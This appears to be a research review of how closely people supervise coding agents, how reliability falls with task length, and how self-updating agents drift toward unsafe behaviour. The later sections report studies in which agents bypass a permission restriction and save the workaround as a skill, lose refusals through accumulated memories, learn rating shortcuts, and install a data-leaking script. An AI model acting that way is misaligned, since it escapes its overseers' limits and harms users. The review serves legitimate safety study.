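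The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own company's code, and the 13.6% may understate how careful people are at work. The lower stakes don't readily explain why refusals fell as prompts accumulated, which is the finding most relevant to fatigue.

Willison (2026), a software developer who has written often about attacks on agents, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to approve every few steps won't make agents safe. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He gives the example of an agent that follows a software package's instructions to fetch some files with a second program, which then steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause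 harm.

Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One user had given Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions. Osmani calls this "permission laundering" and recommends narrower sandboxes and lists of specific commands.

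This makes settings a poor guide to how closely people supervise an agent. Someone in Manual mode with one broad rule may check less than someone in auto mode.

### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public account of how people use these freedoms. It uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own agents. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the company could follow whole sessions and see when the agent started, stopped or was interrupted. The API sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual requests by the agent to use a tool) covers far more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't join the calls into sessions.

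The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that barely changed over several months. The increase in length was mainly among the very longest turns, as the table shows.

| Measure in Claude Code | From | To | What is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with about 750 |
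| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff only | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |

Experienced users approve more automatically and also interrupt more often. According to Anthropic, new users check each action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. At an interruption rate of 9%, the other 91% of turns run uninterrupted, with no record of whether anyone was watching.

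The experienced users in the auto-approve figures were heavy users. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. They may have wanted more autonomy from the beginning, so the figures don't show that a typical user would come to auto-approve twice as often.

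Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic counts Claude's questions as a form of oversight, though it cautions that Claude may not be asking them at the right moments. These figures predate the change of default, and auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions.

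On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of tool calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

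Claude made these judgements from the text around each call. In manual checks, it was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported one when there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, which would raise the share. The 0.8% is a share of actions, not of agents or tasks, so an agent that edits a hundred files and then sends one email to the wrong customer adds very little to it.

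### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". All three pieces of evidence it offers could be explained in other ways.

The longest turns grew steadily between October and January instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product probably contributed, and that existing models were capable of more autonomy than they were using. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work, saw a less steady pattern in its customers' Claude Code records in spring 2026. According to Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, the longest turns spiked above 150 minutes soon after a new model, Opus 4.7, arrived, then settled near 90, within the range of about 70 to 100 minutes seen with the older Opus 4.6.

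Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, their success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled while they intervened less often. They may have been supervising too closely before, as an overhang would imply. But the models may instead have improved over those months and staff loosened control to match, which could happen without any overhang.

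Anthropic sets its turn lengths beside METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. In practice, one Claude Code turn in 1,000 ran longer than about 42 minutes. A time horizon doesn't measure running time, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly. A 50% time horizon also means that the model is expected to fail about half of the tasks of that length, so it is reasonable for a person to check on it.

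Turn length is a weak measure of autonomy. Turns get shorter when a model is faster or when an agent divides work among several helpers, although that agent may be doing more without supervision. Waiting makes turns longer. One agent in the Jellyfish data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another resumed every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output. The one-minute median that Jellyfish reports is not very informative either, because its formula counts in minutes and can't give a lower value.

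An overhang may well exist, especially among new users who approve everything by hand. Its size is unknown, and measuring it would require giving people the same tasks under different levels of supervision and comparing the results. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people using its agent for longer, which is a reason for someone else to run the comparison.

### Later figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

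Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

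Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The number rose with the user's knowledge of the subject, from about five for novices to 12 for experts. Novices achieved a success verifiable from the records in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a professional programmer. Skilled users may let the agent do more on its own because they can describe the job precisely and recognise a bad result, rather than out of habit.

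Anthropic's fifth Economic Index report, based on data from February 2026, also found that people who had used Claude for longer got better results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The sample includes ordinary chat, so it is weaker evidence about agents.

According to OpenAI's figures, people are giving Codex larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need to do the work users requested. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who sent at least one estimated at more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

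A twelvefold rise in five months is hard to dismiss, but the figures count requests and don't show how many Codex completed. Counting users with at least one large request can also exaggerate the change, because someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a large one. The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

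People also run several agents at once, though this is more common inside OpenAI than outside it. In one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of outside users never had two Codex agents working at the same time. At OpenAI only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours a day, which requires several agents working in parallel. Someone running that many agents can't follow each one's steps, so they are less able to make the interruptions that Anthropic treats as a sign of active monitoring.

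Johnston and colleagues, who are OpenAI staff or paid contractors, describe the company as an unusually favourable place for agents, with no limits on use and plenty of shared expertise. Other companies may come to use agents as OpenAI does, but in June the gap between OpenAI and other companies was still wide.

Surveys suggest more cautious use of agents than records from Claude Code and Codex do. Anthropic's February study cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents doing real work for businesses tended to be simple and supervised by people. Both sources can be accurate, because the records overrepresent the people most eager to use agents, while a survey can reach companies that have built something modest, such as an agent that drafts replies for staff to send.

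### Outside software

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Counting tool calls gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, such as editing code, but agent use is probably still concentrated in software engineering.

Programmers can run an agent's code, compare it with the old version and undo it before customers see any change. Checking a contract, a diagnosis or a financial model may take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic expects this difficulty to slow the growth of trust in agents in law, medicine and finance. Moving from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them may also be less safe in those fields, because the person watching would have fewer signs that something had gone wrong.

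Other professions lag behind engineering in OpenAI's data. Among its business customers, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their AI output through Codex rather than ChatGPT, while the average legal worker produced 1.9%. Use can grow quickly when an employer promotes it. In OpenAI's own legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share was close to zero in January 2026 and about 20% in early April, then rose to about 75% within a month during a company campaign with training sessions. These figures measure how much people use the agent, but not how closely they check its work.

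When Claude Code asks to run a command, a programmer can usually tell what the command would do. Anthropic decided it couldn't expect this of the office workers who use Cowork, so it relied on a fixed boundary instead of their approval.

Some agents outside software development already work with little supervision. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude rated agents that traded cryptocurrency at 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test. The risk scores are averages over many similar actions, so a group with a low score can still include a trade that loses a customer's savings.

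### Self-updating agents in the data

None of these datasets separates agents that update themselves from agents that don't. Anthropic's API analysis examines each tool call separately, so it can't show whether an agent carried anything over from an earlier task. The published Claude Code figures group sessions by the user's experience, the difficulty of the task and the kind of work, but not by whether the agent loaded notes it had written. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6% of Codex users use skills, but those skills can be instructions that a person wrote and shared with coworkers.

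So the link between experience and trust could have another explanation. If an agent keeps notes, a user's 750th session may start with hundreds of lessons that the first one lacked. The user may approve more actions automatically because they have become better at working with the agent, or because the agent has learned how to work with them. In the second case, their trust depends partly on a file that the agent can rewrite. Anthropic and OpenAI could both use their existing products to help distinguish these explanations, by comparing equally experienced users with memory switched on and off.

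## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

An agent that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to about 90%. This effect, known as compounding error, can make an agent look more dependable than it is. Someone who watches the 99% agent take 20 steps has an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes, and might then give it a 500-step job, which it would complete without a mistake less than 1% of the time.

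The calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, which is too pessimistic. A coding agent often sees an error message or a failed test and tries again. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the share of steps that leave an uncorrected mistake falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing the 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Mistakes that share a cause are harder to fix. Suppose an agent building an invoicing tool wrongly assumes that the listed prices include tax. It writes both the code and the tests on that assumption, so the tests pass. Starting again may not help, since the same model may well misread the request the same way. An agent may therefore miss every mistake of this kind even if it catches nine in ten of its ordinary ones.

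### How METR measures a time horizon

Most real jobs don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures a job by how long it takes a person. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in METR's original paper on time horizons, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR applies it.

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. This kind of average gives less weight to a few very slow attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
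2. An agent attempts each task in six independent runs. METR's staff look for runs that succeeded through reward hacking and correct their scores.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the length of the task. The curve has the form P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time and β determines how steeply success falls.
4. The value h, where the curve crosses 50%, is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%.

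The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, which takes a programmer about eight hours, is to make a Python tool for testing trading strategies run faster by moving part of its work to graphics chips.

A task's length also depends on who does it. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task with little background on it. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

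### From one hour to a work week

METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update dated 20 November 2026. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal says the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

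These results go well beyond METR's earlier ones, which used a shorter set of tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | "At least" 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks could reliably measure |

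The intervals widen because METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. To find where success drops to 50%, it needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

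*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows how little data lay behind the Opus 4.6 estimate, which was then about 14.5 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to something like eight or 20 hours. The hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it.

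The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the January task set, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for some older models and raised those for some newer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

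Forecasters have tended to expect slower growth. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. A work week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of her original range, though METR measured it on different tasks.

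Doubling the task length does not always represent the same advance in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

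### The half-life model

A 50% horizon is of little use to someone who needs an agent to succeed almost every time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. One alternative is to calculate it from the 50% horizon by assuming how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes the simplest assumption, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The agent's 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. If it completes half of all 16-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks.

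In general, P(t) = 2^(−t/h). Solving for the length at which an agent reaches a given success rate gives t = h × log₂(1/P). With a half-life of 16 hours:

- At 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322, so t is about 5 hours.
- At 99% success, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, so t is about 14 minutes.

By this calculation, a model that can complete two days of work half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than about 15 minutes. The ratio between these task lengths is the same for any half-life, so an agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% on tasks of about 35 minutes.

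Kwa and colleagues' data fit this model only roughly. The model predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon, but they found it was only a sixth to a quarter. Success falls faster than the model predicts on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. Later analyses fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter that lets the failure rate change over the course of a task. A shape of 1 gives Ord's model, and a shape below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Hamilton's estimate that the shape is 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

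The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. The second and third curves are set so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with Kwa and colleagues' results.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 6% |
| METR's type of curve (β = 0.86) | 3.2 hours | 5 minutes | 23% |
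| Weibull curve (shape 0.7) | 3.2 hours | 2 minutes | 16% |

The half-life model is therefore a fair rough guide to 80% reliability. At 99%, the estimate depends on which of the three curves is used, and the simplest curve gives the most optimistic estimate.

### Do agents become safer as they go?

According to Zhao, Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents probably fail less often per minute as a task goes on. This would be encouraging for long unsupervised runs, because an agent that had worked well for ten hours would be less likely to fail in the eleventh than it had been in the first.

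But the curve can also flatten when the hourly risk of failure within each task stays constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of failure in each hour of work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 72.5% of the time on average, so 27.5% of runs appear to fail in the first hour. The average is 33.4% on eight-hour tasks and 31.6% on nine-hour tasks, so only about 5% of the runs that reach the ninth hour appear to fail during it. This rate is lower because the agent has already failed nearly all of the hard tasks by then, so the surviving runs are mostly easy ones.

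Zhao proves that a horizon curve of the usual shape could come from a failure rate that falls during each task or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The curve is even consistent with a failure rate that rises during each task. Testing more tasks of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because each task gives only a success or a failure at a single length.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row would therefore be four times shorter than for a single success. In METR's data it is only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao discusses. In Zhao's model, this suggests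 that the failure rate rises as the agent gets further into a task, which is the opposite of Ord's later view.

Even this reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on two openly available reasoning models, using an artificial task whose steps a program could check one by one. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps lowered the model's accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest single cause for both models was the longer lists they had to read, though this explained only about half of the second model's drop. When the lists stayed the same, asking for more steps made little difference to the first model's accuracy but still lowered the second's.

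These tasks were short and artificial, but they show that an agent can do worse on a step just because the step is part of a larger job. METR's data don't yet show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail after working well for ten hours.

### Average success and consistency

An agent with a 50% success rate might always complete half of its tasks and always fail the other half, or it might have an even chance on every task. A user can learn which jobs to give the first kind of agent, but the second kind could fail on a job that it completed yesterday.

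Real agents are somewhere in between. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It succeeded on about half of all attempts, yet it could complete about a third of the tasks six times in a row. If every attempt had an even chance of success, it would do that on fewer than 2% of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. According to Zhao, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

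Researchers measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. It is stricter than pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions of a program and keep the one that works. Pass^k is more relevant when an agent processes refunds on its own, because each attempt may move real money.

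A highly consistent agent can still be wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. If six wrong answers all pass a faulty test, the user gets none of the warning that six failures would give. METR reads suspicious runs for this reason, but people who use agents at work may see only that the test passed.

### Success on real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program can score them, but much real work has neither feature. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

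The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

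OpenAI has published the most detailed success rates from everyday use. Its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), announced that the company had an automated "research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* highlights the finding that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight human hours needed at least one human intervention.

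A single human intervention can greatly improve an agent's chance of success. An agent with a half-life of four hours, working alone, completes an eight-hour task 25% of the time. If a person checks the work halfway through and corrects any errors, only the second half has to go well, and the chance of success rises to 50%. A company that counts assisted and unassisted successes together may report a rate twice as high as the agent would achieve unsupervised.

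In November, OpenAI gave separate figures for work that agents completed without help. The table uses the estimates from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the last column shows the values expected for October if the failure rate were constant.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Prediction for October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | (starting point) |
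| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 21% |

If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length should square the success rate, which would take it from 46% to 21%. The actual rate was 35%, so success fell more slowly than the half-life model predicts, as in METR's data. This may be partly because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and people probably give an agent a full day's work only when they expect it to succeed. Their choices also complicate the trend, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October, and the researchers may have learned what to delegate as well as received better models.

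Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). An overall success rate would therefore be a poor guide for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised on either job.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code had a success rate of 76% in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure covers tasks of all lengths, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 35% or 46%. Claude also judged the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. A session could therefore count as a success even if it left a bug that nobody noticed at the time. Still, the rise is too large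 to dismiss, and Anthropic also found that its staff were correcting and redirecting Claude less often.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. For the same models, Naam finds that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, the benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate (about 12 minutes).

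The gap between time horizons on benchmarks and in real use is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, not measured by METR. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. If one in five of the tasks that researchers delegated were impossible, a perfect agent would score only 80%, even on the shortest ones. Such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon but affect a 50% horizon much less. The 50% figures still show a large gap. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on slightly under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR's benchmark horizon had reached a work week.

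### Runs that last for days or weeks

Agents can already keep working for much longer than these success rates suggest. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents spent a total of 800 hours studying an AI safety problem, namely how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing.

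The experiment's 800 hours are a total for agents working in parallel, so they do not show that Claude has an 800-hour time horizon. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and much of this work may have consisted of shorter attempts. The agents could also see from a score when an idea had worked, so a failed experiment used up some time but did not ruin the project. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic uses in its products.

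The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for two weeks and AIDE² for eight days. Both systems tested every new version of the agent and could go back to an earlier one, so most attempts could fail without ending the run. A long project is much riskier when mistakes accumulate unnoticed, as they might if an agent managed a company's accounts for a month and nobody checked them against the bank's records.

### Whether memory makes agents more reliable

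A self-improving agent should, in principle, avoid some of these failures, since one correct note can prevent the same mistake in every later run. METR's horizons don't capture this benefit because an agent starts each run without the lessons from earlier ones. METR also compares agents with people who are new to the project. An agent with months of good notes might therefore do better on familiar work than its published horizon suggests.

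The best controlled evidence comes from the AppWorld test. Learned guidelines raised the agent's overall success rate, and they raised the share of tasks it completed in every version by about four times as much. Success in every version roughly measures consistency, so the guidelines may have helped mainly by making the agent's success depend less on a task's details. This was an early result from one model on one benchmark, and the test did not follow the agent over weeks of work.

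Memory can also make an agent repeat its mistakes. A static agent that misreads a log on one run may read it correctly on the next. If a self-updating agent saves the misreading as a lesson, it starts every later run with the same error, so repeated attempts no longer give it independent chances to succeed. Piao and colleagues found that 10 of 36 learned skills made an agent worse on new tasks, which suggests that this problem can occur in practice.

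A proper test would give two copies of the same agent the same sequence of jobs for several weeks, with memory switched on for only one of them, and repeat the whole sequence several times. Repeating only the individual jobs would not be enough, because an agent that changes between attempts may succeed because of what it learned earlier or fail because of a bad note it saved.

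## How self-updating can weaken safe behaviour

A self-improving agent can pass its safety tests and later fail the same tests without anyone attacking it. The agent keeps updates that help it finish tasks, and it stays cautious only if updates are also selected for caution. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission restriction to make a repair. The repair works, and the agent saves the workaround as a general repair skill. It then uses this skill in later tasks without any record of where the skill came from.

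The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how well a proposed update worked from whether the agent has permission to use it more widely. Finishing a task shows only how well the update worked. Refusing a request or stopping to ask usually leaves the task unfinished, so an agent that learns from its successes collects few examples of either. The survey describes this as a possible cause of drift and does not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

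### Four routes to misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) and looked for it in four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which the agent calls its model and combines the answers). The table gives their main results.

| Route | System | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
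| Model | Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | SE-Agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | AgentNet's memory on seven models | Actions against the interests of users or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools the agent wrote | Eight models | Unsafe handling of a second task | No figure | 65.5% | Not tested |
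| Tools from the internet | Qwen3-235B | Refusals of malicious code | No figure | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | AFlow on Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues tested versions built on four Qwen2.5 models, and all of them became less safe. When they repeated the training and measured safety every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on its recent failures, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and started clicking on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

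Memory had a large effect on refusals without any change to the model's weights. SE-Agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and recorded strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced working code.

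The AgentNet test examined a different failure, in which an agent learns a shortcut to good ratings. In one case, a medical agent whose memory associated reassurance with satisfied patients told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. GPT-5 did best of the seven models but still made similar choices in most cases. Shao and colleagues wrote these memories by hand, so the test shows how models respond to a misleading history, not how often they acquire one. They also let one agent build its own memory over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and its safety then fell sharply within ten rounds.

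To test tools that agents make themselves, the researchers gave each agent a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive that could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Depending on the model, agents handled the second task unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. This doesn't show that reusing tools made the agents less safe, because an agent that wrote new code each time might make the same mistakes. Unlike this test, the test of tools from the internet simulated an attack, with malicious code that the researchers had hidden in copies of popular projects.

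AFlow rewrote its workflow over 20 rounds to score better on programming problems. The winning version generated three answers and chose among them. When a request was harmful, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous one. Even before these changes, the agent had refused only about a third of harmful requests.

Most of the fixes were single instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules. They helped, sometimes a lot, but where Shao and colleagues had measured an agent's starting level, no fix brought the agent back to it.

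### Whether newer models repeat the result

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including the somewhat newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers let the agents build up memories from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. With these memories, all seven models carried out more of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks. On one set of browser tasks, the share carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude and from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek.

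Longer prompts can make models less careful, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the memories with extra description of the same length. Claude's rate in the browser went back to 17%, so the content of the memories must have caused the rise. Giving the agent more memories at once raised the rate further.

The researchers read the individual failures and found that most came from memories about how to get things done, such as "open, then place". Some of the rise in unsafe behaviour reflects greater skill. In 39% of the household cases where memory turned Claude's behaviour from safe to unsafe, the main cause was a memory that corrected the format of its output, so a harmful action that would previously have failed now ran.

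Zhao and colleagues also let agents remember refusing harmful requests. These agents behaved more safely but completed fewer harmless tasks, because they began refusing some of them too.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied skills instead of memories. They tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with several methods for learning skills, in 21 combinations. Each agent worked through nine malicious tasks mixed with nine harmless ones, then did three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only its saved skills. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address and wants it saved as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts on a new machine, and the agent installs the leaking script there too.

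All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. On average, 13.1% of the final harmless tasks ended in harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced the earlier malicious tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience can make an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request, but in Mao and colleagues' tests it seldom led the agent to do harm when the request was harmless.

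Every agent in Mao and colleagues' study, including Claude Code and Codex, ran on the same Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.7, which had weak safeguards in this setting. Even with no saved skills, the agents completed 44% to 65% of the malicious tasks. We can't infer from these results how Claude Code behaves with a Claude model or Codex with an OpenAI one.

Another benchmark, *MemEvoBench* (2026), supports the same conclusion, since removing the memories substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. The effect has appeared with several kinds of memory and many models, though its size varies widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was over a year old by the end of 2026.

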